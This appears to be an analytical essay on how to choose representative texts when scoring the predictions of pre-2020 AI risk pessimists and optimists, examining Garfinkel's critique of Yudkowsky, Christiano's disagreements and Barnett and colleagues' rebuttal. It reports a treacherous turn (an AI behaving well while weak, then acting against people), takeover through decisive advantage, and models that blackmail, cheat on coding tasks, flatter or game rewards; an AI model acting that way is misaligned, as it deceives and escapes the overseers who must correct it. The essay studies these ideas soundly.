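# Choosing Representative Texts When Judging the Predictions of AI Risk Pessimists and Optimists

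## Camps, texts and attributed predictions

Well before 2020, researchers and writers were arguing in print about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's survival. Pessimists are people who, before 2020, considered it a serious threat, while optimists are people who then considered the threat small, remote or easy to handle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, and timelines are estimates of when it will arrive. Takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it, which might last days or decades. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

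Later assessments of who was right in those years conflict. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that he had been plainly wrong to dismiss people worried about AI in a 2015 Vox article. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, concluded that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares had not foreseen today's language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. Both parties have a stake in the matter, since Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long taken AI risk seriously, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

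Still, both essays could have reached their verdicts without misreading anyone, because they discuss different people. Barnett and colleagues respond to Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing mostly on a 2025 book. As evidence of good forecasting, Matthews cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who at the end of 2024 predicted the next year of AI quite accurately, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, compared with the $650–700 billion that Matthews thinks likely. Those forecasts all date from after 2020, so they are evidence about the pre-2020 pessimists only if the same outlook produced the forecasts and the earlier pessimism.

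A camp is a group of people classed together by their view of AI risk, whether or not they see themselves as a group. Only individuals publish forecasts, so a camp's "prediction" is always an attributed prediction, meaning a forecast that a later reader assigns to the camp based on particular texts. Those texts are the corpus, and the selection rule, stated or not, determines which texts are included. An exemplar is one author or text that stands for the whole camp. Barnett and colleagues openly use one. They could find no single text that unites the people worried about AI, so they chose the community's "central figure".

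Too few assessments state a rule for choosing texts. Luu's *Futurist predictions* took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examined predictions old enough to check. Because someone else had drawn up the list, this rule left little room to favour a conclusion. Cherry-picking, at the other extreme, means choosing texts because they support a conclusion already held. Garfinkel (2022) applied the word to his own list of Yudkowsky's errors in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Texts can also be chosen without regard to camp. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores surveyed experts' forecasts of AI milestones and finds six that were too early and six that were too late, but it does not directly measure the accuracy of pessimists or optimists.

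### The writers

Among those who worried before 2020:

- Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned against assuming too early that we understand what AI will do.
- Nick Bostrom, philosopher: *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the first AI to far surpass humans could take control of the future, probably with catastrophic results.
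- Stuart Russell, computer scientist: *Human Compatible* (2019) argued that machines built to pursue fixed objectives become dangerous as they become capable.
- Paul Christiano, alignment researcher: Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a gradual loss of human control, possibly ending in sudden breakdown.
- Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set out practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as a system that games its own reward.

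Among those less worried:

- Robin Hanson, economist: Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, and Hanson argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated content.
- Yann LeCun, machine learning researcher: "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
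- Andrew Ng, machine learning researcher: in 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.
- Oren Etzioni, computer scientist: a 2016 article in MIT Technology Review used his own survey of AI researchers to argue that experts did not see superintelligence as a near threat.
- Rodney Brooks, roboticist: "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (2017) argued that people mistake a machine's skill at one task for general competence.
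- Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist: "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) argued that deep learning alone would not reach general intelligence.
- Steven Pinker, psychologist: *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argued that intelligence does not imply a will to power and that engineers build in safeguards.

A roster like this one includes writers because they are prominent, and it omits the many AI researchers who had a view but never wrote it down.

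### Members, texts and weights

Anyone who uses such a roster to judge a camp's predictions has to decide who belongs to the camp, which of each member's texts count, and how much weight each text gets. People often make these choices without noticing that they are separate.

Christiano's case shows that the predictions attributed to a camp depend on who is counted in it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the number made up, and it left out most of the other concerns people class as AI risk. He said it was lower than the estimate of everyone at MIRI but higher than that of almost everyone in the world at large. Losing a tenth of the future's expected value is serious, so he counts as a pessimist on the definition given above. A reader who uses the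 word only for people as worried as MIRI will exclude him, and will therefore exclude his account of a gradual catastrophe from what "the pessimists" predicted.

Knowing who belongs to a camp does not settle which of their texts represent it. Christiano also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and a reader who knew him only from that paper would think his concern was cleaning robots that misbehave. A text may also discuss an idea without endorsing it. In 2015 Matthews challenged the case for funding MIRI with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it seems worth pursuing despite the tiny chance that the promise is true. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, a defender of MIRI objected that Yudkowsky had invented the case as an unsolved problem, and that MIRI had long since rejected it as a reason for action. Yudkowsky did belong to the camp,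 but he had offered the puzzle as a difficulty for decision theory.

Weights are easiest to see in symbols. Suppose a corpus has n texts, text i gives probability pᵢ to some event, and the reader gives it weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. One natural way to state the camp's attributed prediction is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The choice of members and texts determines which p's appear in the sum, and the weights determine how much each one affects the total. Using an exemplar means setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. Most of the pre-2020 texts give no probabilities, so the reader also supplies the p's by interpreting the texts.

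The weighting problem remains even when the corpus is fixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews about 700 pages of a single debate between two people, so the choice of people and texts is already settled. The reviewer concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", but acknowledges that other weightings of the topics would support anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

### More than one argument for worry

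These choices matter more because the pessimists held different arguments, so a competent statement of one may not represent the others. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traced how their reasons had multiplied. Adamczewski wrote the essay in February 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published it unrevised that May, warning of "significant flaws".

He starts with *Superintelligence* and reads Bostrom's argument as having three parts: the alignment problem is the source of the danger, AI will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump in capability, and existential catastrophe is therefore likely. Much of the argument depends on the jump, which would let one system gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The jump would also rule out solving alignment by trial and error, because there would be no series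 of slightly stronger systems to learn from. Finally, it would make possible a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against people once it can win. With gradual progress, weaker systems would presumably try the same deception and get caught.

Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept the concern about alignment but did not assume a jump. They argued that if people deploy advanced AI widely before solving alignment, human values will gradually lose influence over the future. In a comment under the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained that Bostrom's scenario requires a large gap between the strongest AI and its nearest rivals, while the gradual one requires only a gap between AIs and humans. Adamczewski then listed dangers that depend on neither alignment nor a jump: misuse, a greater chance of war between great powers, and competition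 that erodes what people value. He thought these were rarely existential in scale.

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, also found several arguments, having counted at least six by the end of a conference that January. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others, though Ngo granted that his categories overlapped.

If AI improves step by step for a decade, makes money and does mostly what users ask, that would be real evidence against the argument in *Superintelligence*, which involves a sudden jump, but hardly any evidence against *What failure looks like*. Christiano expected people to get richer for a while, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. That makes his account harder to refute, which a reader should count as a weakness. Garfinkel found a related vagueness in the phrase "humanity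 losing control of its future", which had increasingly replaced talk of quick extinction. He noted that no generation chose the rise of agriculture or of the state, so it is unclear what control there is to lose.

Weighting texts by detail also gives a different result here from weighting them by date. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. A reader who favours the most fully developed text would therefore test the prediction of a jump, while one who favours the latest pre-2020 statement would test the prediction of a slow decline.

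One critic of Ngo's history suggested that the boundary of the group had changed more than anyone's opinion: many people already thought in 2010 that misuse was the main danger, and by 2019 the group included them. Another reported that many who relied on the discontinuity argument thought a jump less likely than not, but prepared for it because the stakes were so high. If that is right, smooth progress should only slightly lower the score of someone who gave the jump one chance in five. Ngo himself allowed that readers may have misinterpreted the early proponents, or that the proponents may have emphasized some of their beliefs over others. In the second case, even a complete corpus of early texts would give a skewed picture of what the proponents thought.

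### Two kinds of optimist

"Optimist" covers at least as wide a range of views as "pessimist". Capability skeptics are optimistic because they think very capable AI is far off, or impossible with current methods. Alignment optimists expect very capable AI but think people can make it do what they want. In the works listed above, Ng, Etzioni, Brooks and Marcus argued about capability, while Pinker's book and LeCun's article with Zador are largely about motive. Hanson fits neither description well, since he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how sudden and concentrated a takeoff would be. Marcus's 2018 paper is about the limits of a technique, so a reader who counts it as a prediction of safety is inferring a view about danger from a view about progress.

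Capability skeptics and alignment optimists can be wrong in opposite ways, so "the optimists were wrong" could describe any of three outcomes. If AI progress stalls for fifty years, the skeptics were right, and the alignment optimists' confidence in human control is never tested. If AI advances quickly and stays under human control, the skeptics were wrong about the technology, even though the catastrophe they dismissed did not happen, and the alignment optimists were right about both progress and control. If AI advances quickly and escapes control, the alignment optimists were right about progress but wrong about the danger.

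This partly explains why Matthews's account conflicts with that of Barnett and colleagues. Matthews credits people worried about AI with being open to the idea that it would improve quickly and reshape society, and he corrects his younger self, who doubted that AI would become so capable. Barnett and colleagues' dispute is about alignment. They argue that developers can make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. Both could be right. One commenter on the forum copy of Matthews's essay made the same distinction. He had once thought AI would amount to nothing and now accepted that the safety community had been right about its progress, but he wrote that whether the community had done much about the risk was "a different debate".

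### What a verdict is for

Which texts a reader should choose depends on what the verdict is for, and people want one for at least three reasons.

Someone testing an argument needs the text that states it most fully, and how many people believed it matters little. *Superintelligence* is the right text for the argument from a sudden jump in AI capabilities, even if most people worried about AI risk no longer relied on it by 2019. The usual mistake is to answer a weak man, an opponent who is quoted accurately but is weaker than others, and then treat the whole case as answered.

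Someone deciding whom to trust needs a person's whole record, including the misses. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, he and Ngo disagreed about what to trust a person with a mixed record for. Ngo held that such a record is to be expected when someone works in a new field, and that the main use of deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily mean someone's probabilities deserve unusual weight, and that it makes a practical difference whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Each view suits different decisions. A student choosing what to read can follow Ngo, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs a probability, and originality is poor evidence that someone's probabilities are good.

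A historian wants to know what people believed and what those beliefs led them to do. Influence matters a great deal for that purpose, but Garfinkel argued that it is irrelevant to how much someone's predictions should be trusted. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had then planted the same ideas in his readers' heads. Yudkowsky's forecasts would deserve as much credence as they do now, but a historian would have to tell a very different story. The historian's corpus is also the hardest to assemble, because much of the argument took place in private. One reader of Adamczewski's essay was reluctant to comment on it, guessing that it had already circulated as a shared document and been discussed at length in private, and that anything worth adding might have come up there.

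## Treating the best-known author as the camp

The quickest way to judge a camp is by its most famous member. For AI pessimists, that is usually Yudkowsky, and there are good reasons besides convenience to choose him.

One reason is that readers take opinions from people as well as from arguments. Newcomers to AI risk cannot check most of the reasoning, so they rely on whoever seems to have thought about it longest. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time on the subject than anyone else, and that he and Bostrom had done the most to develop and spread concern about it. Garfinkel wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction by AI as close to certain. He later observed that many readers had been shaken by the essay although it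 contained no substantial new argument, which suggests that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people even without his reasons. If much of a camp took its view from one person, their agreement with him adds little independent evidence, and his record is a fair guide to how far to trust the rest.

Naming one person in advance also stops a defender from answering every failed prediction by pointing to a colleague who got it right. Among several hundred people who worry about AI, someone will have predicted almost any outcome, so if that defense were allowed, nobody could ever show that the camp was wrong. Yudkowsky was known for his views on AI long before anyone could check them, so a critic who picks him for his fame is not picking him for his errors.

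Choosing an author by fame is still not neutral. Dramatic predictions attract more readers than hedged ones, so the best-known member of a camp is likely to be more confident than most of the others, which matters here because Garfinkel accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence.

### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel's thesis was about Yudkowsky alone. He argued that people estimating AI risk should give Yudkowsky's view no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length, and supported this with six examples from Yudkowsky's past.

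Garfinkel considered two of them fairly clear-cut. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by his guess no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. To prevent extinction, he wanted to build superintelligence first, which Garfinkel believes was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. Then, in 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute worked on a new programming language, Flare, for this purpose, and claimed in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky told potential recruits that his current theory of AI might let the project manage with only a few people,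 if they were brilliant.

Yudkowsky made both of these failed predictions before he became a pessimist about AI. In 1999 he wanted superintelligence to come sooner, and in 2001 he was trying to build it. He has since disowned his work from before 2003, and according to Garfinkel, his writing about those years mostly explains why he took so long to see misaligned AI as a danger. Both predictions are relevant to Yudkowsky's judgement about technology, which was Garfinkel's subject. But a reader who counts them as predictions of the pessimist camp holds its members responsible for their best-known author's earlier views.

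The next three examples were, in Garfinkel's word, disputable. The first comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky's typical scenario there was that a small programming team with modest computers would find a few deep insights and write an AI able to reprogram itself, which would soon take over the world. Garfinkel found four main reasons for this in the debate:

- A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte.
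- The brain does not look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
- A small difference in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and yet it produced the human mind.

He thought these were far too weak to justify Yudkowsky's confidence in the conclusion. He also thought the following decade of AI, which required enormous amounts of computing power and data, had gone more as Hanson expected.

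This example also shows how a quotation can lose its qualifications. Garfinkel writes in the main text that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. A footnote shows that Hanson raised the number, and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end of the process, after "some number of years" in which people pushed the AI up to a critical point. Garfinkel reasonably says that the forecast remains extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, but anyone who copies the sentence without the footnote will attribute to Yudkowsky a figure he partly rejected.

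The other two disputable examples concern the strength of arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's view, the case for AI risk still had large gaps. Yudkowsky also relied on coherence arguments, which start from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The argument is that a capable AI will come to behave this way too. Yudkowsky put it near the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Shah objected that the theorem implies little about how an AI will act, because one can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing some utility function.

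Garfinkel's sixth example was Yudkowsky's apparent failure to take the other five into account in public. So the list contains three forecasts, two criticisms of reasoning that no future event could settle, and a complaint about attitude. Only the 2008 forecast comes from a time when Yudkowsky was a pessimist about AI.

### How the examples reached the list

Garfinkel put the words "cherry-picked" in the heading above his examples and told readers that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In a footnote he said that cherry-picking from someone's record is normally bad, even when the writer admits to it, but that he hoped it was fair against a person who is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. That defence works for readers who have seen only the successes, because Garfinkel's list supplies some of what they are missing. But combining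 the successes Yudkowsky chose with the failures Garfinkel chose does not produce a representative sample, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the LessWrong forum's notice of the post, asked why Garfinkel had not simply picked his examples fairly rather than post something he knew was "strongly misleading". Another critic complained that the title promised an even-handed analysis. Garfinkel replied that he had flagged the selection in the introduction, in the heading and in an italicized paragraph below it. He conceded that the bland title, which he had chosen to keep the discussion calm, might have been a mistake. The warnings are hard to miss, but a reader who knows that a sample is biased cannot tell how much to discount it without knowing how the writer chose it.

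Garfinkel supplied that information after the discussion and called leaving it out a significant oversight. Some years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads to learn the history of the AI risk community. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky had worked from a dramatic, confident belief about technology at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out wrong. For the post, Garfinkel used the first examples that came to mind, meaning them to be the leading belief of each stage. He then realized that he could not show that they were, and that with more thought he might want to add more flattering ones. He did not want to do a thorough accounting, so he dropped the claim that the examples were representative and called them cherry-picked.

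This account makes the list look somewhat better than its label did. "The leading belief of each stage of a career" is a real selection rule that limits the critic to one example per stage. If most of those examples were errors, that would be strong evidence. Garfinkel had the beginnings of such a rule but had not checked his examples against it.

He would also have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or presented the examples simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would have made it clearer that he was criticising people who were very confident of a fast takeoff back in the early or mid-2000s, when its proponents had not yet answered many of the arguments for a slow one. He might have dropped the coherence example, because comments by Shah and another critic had shown him a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant. He still thought Yudkowsky's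 record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

One commenter objected to the 1999 example because Yudkowsky was barely 20 at the time, and said he had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Another thought the essay was no more telling than bad high-school homework. Garfinkel, who had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice in the post, answered that few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. The old belief also closely resembled what Yudkowsky was saying about AI in 2022. Garfinkel added that when forecasts take decades to resolve, the old examples are the ones whose outcomes are known. These are fair reasons to count the essay when judging Yudkowsky, but much weaker reasons to count it when judging his colleagues, who share his worry but not necessarily his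 habits of mind.

### What one found quotation is worth

How much a critic learns from an embarrassing quotation depends on how hard the critic had to look for it. Suppose a camp has produced 1,000 documents, and a critic wants to know whether it held a particular view. Suppose also that 5% of the documents would state the view if the camp held it, and 0.5% would state it even if the camp did not, because somebody was careless, joking, or arguing for effect. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the camp held the view, divided by its probability if the camp did not. Multiplying the critic's initial odds that the camp held the view by this ratio gives the updated odds.

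If a document drawn at random states the view, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, and a reader who began at even odds should be about 91% sure that the camp held it.

Now search all 1,000 documents for a single statement of the view. If the camp held it, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically 1. If the camp did not hold it, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.993. The ratio is about 1.007, and the same reader should move from 50% to 50.2%. In between, the value of the find falls steadily as the search grows:

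| Documents searched | Chance of a find if the camp held the view | Chance of a find if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 99.3% | 1.007 |

The quotation could be the same sentence in every row.

The calculation assumes that each document states the view independently and at the same rate, that the search misses nothing, and that the critic reports only that a quotation exists. The first assumption is false for real documents, because people repeat themselves and one eccentric author can write a whole cluster of documents that state the view. The critic can remove the need for the third by reporting how many documents state the view. At these rates, about 50 documents in 1,000 should state it if the camp holds it, and about five if it doesn't. Finding 48 would therefore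 nearly prove that the camp holds the view, and finding none in a full search would nearly prove that it doesn't.

Both rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to the accidental one. If a view is so odd that only one document in 10,000 would state it by accident, a search of all 1,000 would turn up a stray statement less than 10% of the time, and the ratio for a single find would still be about 10. Some documents are also better evidence of a view than others. Garfinkel's nanotechnology example is relatively strong, because a belief that helped motivate the founding of an institute is unlikely to be a stray remark. His evidence from Flare is weaker, since he was not sure whether Yudkowsky or someone else had written the boastful description.

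Garfinkel acknowledged that a critic might be able to compile a similar list about any other public intellectual. Such a list is easier to compile for someone who has published a lot, as Yudkowsky has. The book of his debate with Hanson alone is 741 pages long.

### Writers who claim more

Ngo objected to the post, calling a mixed record normal in a new field. Ngo also argued in the comments that when nobody could write such a post about a researcher, it is usually because the researcher has never made any big claims. Suppose one writer makes 40 bold claims and gets 28 right, while another makes five and gets three right. The first has the better record, 70% against 60%, but only the first has made enough errors to fill a list of six.

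Ngo also saw that lists of misses unfairly favour cautious people, who publish estimates already adjusted for what everyone else thinks, over people who publish their own conclusions. If readers then defer to the cautious, they are deferring to people who already defer to others, and the original thinkers lose their influence.

Shah replied that this was a researcher's perspective, and that people who have to make decisions need the probabilities. He took Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom from AI to be something like 99.99%. On that estimate, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. On Shah's own estimate of below 50%, that work makes a difference in more than half of futures.

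Both agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and Ngo proposed correcting for it. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the key claims behind his research, and every other safety researcher gives them 10%. Halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, give it 30% of the weight, and the result is

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

or about twice the 10% that the others would give by themselves. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with two terms in it. Taking Yudkowsky as the exemplar means giving his uncorrected figure all the weight, which produces 90%. Ngo was defending Yudkowsky's importance as a thinker, and his method still arrives at less than a quarter of that.

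### A book in place of a community

Garfinkel noted that many experts besides Yudkowsky were very worried about AI. He himself put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. Barnett and colleagues, the three founders of Mechanize, by contrast, responded to a whole community by answering Yudkowsky. They found no text that unites the community, so they chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case.

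The book compares training an AI to evolution and argues that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has power, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that the comparison fails because evolution can act on the brain only through the genome, which holds little information, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They prefer to compare training with human learning, which has fairly predictable results. For example, people who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest generally come to condemn it too.

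Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues consider these faults rare and recognizably human. They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI. Their example is Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI to stay in that middle range for a long time, during which people can notice and correct problems.

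One commenter replied to the first of these points that developers do adjust every parameter, but through a simple loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and a simple update rule, which would easily fit into DNA. In the commenter's view, developers could in principle exercise fine control over each weight, but nobody does so in practice.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right in all these exchanges, they have refuted only one book from 2025. Their charge of failed foresight concerns what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote years earlier, but to support it they quote only the book and its online appendix, although Barnett had examined some of MIRI's older writing in 2023. Their essay also starts from the premise that no text unites the community, and if that is true, refuting one text does not refute other people's arguments for worry.

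Readers debated this in the comments on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay that Vasco Grilo posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. A commenter named Tristan agreed that no standard text exists, but said a critic can read several and answer the best form of the argument. He thought the argument didn't need the claim about alien preferences, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. He and some friends had read Yudkowsky and Soares's new book, found flaws in it, and worked out how to repair the argument. Yarrow Bouchard answered that a repaired argument belongs to the people who repaired it. Bouchard said Yudkowsky and Soares would almost certainly reject Tristan's version, and that a reviewer may fairly assume their book presents their case as they intend it. But Bouchard conceded that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares, or their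 book, does not refute the views of the safety community as a whole.

Tristan's demand is right for someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous. Bouchard's rule matters more when judging past predictions, because a repair someone makes in 2026 cannot have been a prediction before 2020.

A famous author can get undeserved credit as well as undeserved blame. In the same thread, a commenter disputed the idea that MIRI or Yudkowsky had correctly predicted how language models would misbehave. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, had long known that systems exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in circles. If the misbehaviour in question is this kind of exploitation, Yudkowsky's warnings restated what specialists already knew.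 A reader who treats him as representative of the pessimists may still credit them with a successful prediction.

### Where other pessimists disagreed with him

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. He did not mean it to be exhaustive, so the totals matter less than which points he agrees with and which he disputes.

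Many of Christiano's agreements with Yudkowsky concern the final danger. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. He
disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points about the period before that. He expected AI to get better at improving itself gradually, with no crucial threshold. He thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment from experiments on weaker systems, and that such systems would speed up alignment research before AI became catastrophically dangerous. He also thought five years of progress in language modelling had made it more plausible that developers could build powerful AI by training it to imitate human thought, an approach Yudkowsky was fairly confident would not work.

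We can test predictions about how AI will develop long before we can test predictions about where it will lead. A reader who treats Yudkowsky as representative of all pessimists will therefore attribute his early misses to people like Christiano, who disagreed with him on those points. Christiano's list dates from 2022, so it cannot by itself show what he thought before 2020, but his 2019 account of a gradual catastrophe already differed from Yudkowsky's view in the same direction.

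Christiano also complained about Yudkowsky's record. He called it impossible to assess, because Yudkowsky often takes something that will matter in the long run and claims it will matter soon, but late enough that no current evidence counts against the claim. He did name two forecasts he considered wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano, a fellow pessimist, made much the same criticism three years before Barnett and colleagues called Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable, and he offered to compete with Yudkowsky on any set of predictions Yudkowsky chose.

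The comments under the list suggest that such disagreement was more common than the written record shows. One commenter said they would have endorsed nearly all of the list without knowing who had written it. Another had privately listed his own disagreements when Yudkowsky's latest essay appeared, and they overlapped heavily with Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had held back until Christiano spoke. A commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* suspected that people in the field who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly do not bother to engage with him. If so, anyone who judges from published texts will overestimate how typical his views are.

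Adding a second author as an example helps only a little. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* uses Christiano to represent "Prosers", who expect gradual progress and trust experiments, and Yudkowsky to represent "Poets", who expect sudden jumps and put more faith in theory. The reviewer counted most people in industry safety groups as Prosers, which would make Yudkowsky a poor guide to their views. But this is one person's impression, and a survey, such as the 2021 survey of safety researchers, is a better way to find out. The reviewer identified as a Poet, yet expected AI to arrive later than either man did and was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then rejected the description of himself, writing that he did not expect solutions on paper to work either and that he wanted humanity to back off and augment its own intelligence first.

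Researchers at his own institute, MIRI, also had no consensus on timelines, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Their aggregated estimate gave medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by, for example, 2035. On average, the staff had become moderately more inclined to expect it before then, partly because AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had surpassed the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough.

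MIRI does not appear to have published the individual estimates, and an aggregate doesn't show how much they differed. If half of an organization's staff gave AGI before 2035 a 20% chance and the other half gave it 60%, the average would be 40%, which nobody believed, and the estimate of any one researcher chosen to represent the group would be 20 points away from it.

The choice of text determines whether a reader can score MIRI's prediction yet. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast can be scored as a miss, because its range of dates ended in 2020 without AGI, but MIRI's 2017 statement can't be scored before 2035. Even then, "medium-to-high" will be too vague to score precisely.

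Yudkowsky's personal timeline is also hard to determine. One forum commenter estimated his median as 2029. The estimate was based on a 2021 remark that Yudkowsky's behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050, a 2022 tweet that children conceived that year had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, a 2023 article, and his bets on a prediction market. These sources all date from after 2020, so they cannot show what Yudkowsky estimated when MIRI wrote its statement.

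## The strongest version or the typical member

If one famous author doesn't represent a camp well, a reader can instead judge the camp by the best argument anyone in it has made, or by what its ordinary members believed. Both choices sound fair, but they often lead to different texts.

The case for judging a camp by its best argument is that the camp can be right for reasons most of its members never gave. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo credited the AI researcher Beth Barnes with comparing AI safety to a movement against nuclear weapons before they existed. Such a movement in the 1930s or early 1940s might have had reasons as varied as those of AI safety researchers, and some would look silly now, but its worry would have been sound. Ngo also held that the quality of arguments matters much more than their number, since weak arguments are easy to make up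 and one strong argument can outweigh them all.

The argument for using the typical member is that a movement's track record consists of the forecasts its members made. Suppose nine in ten members of that imaginary movement had expected a test explosion to ignite the atmosphere, and one in ten had expected an arms race. Most members' forecasts would have been wrong even though the movement's best argument was right. Anyone deciding in 1960 whether to trust the same people's next warning would need to know that most of them had been wrong before.

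### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

A critic can quote a camp accurately and still treat it unfairly. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added to the familiar straw man, which distorts what somebody said, a second form that distorts nobody's words. As Ribeiro (2008) summarized the difference in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, a critic commits the representation form by misstating the strength of an opponent's particular argument, and the selection form by picking a relatively weak opponent to answer, which misstates the strength of the opposition in general or the state of the whole debate.

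Matthews's use of Pascal's mugging against MIRI in 2015 comes close to misrepresenting MIRI, because MIRI had already rejected the reasoning he challenged. Matthews also claimed that anyone who wants to reduce existential risk must be able to tell a success probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* replied that this claim needed an argument about the likelihoods, which Matthews had not given.

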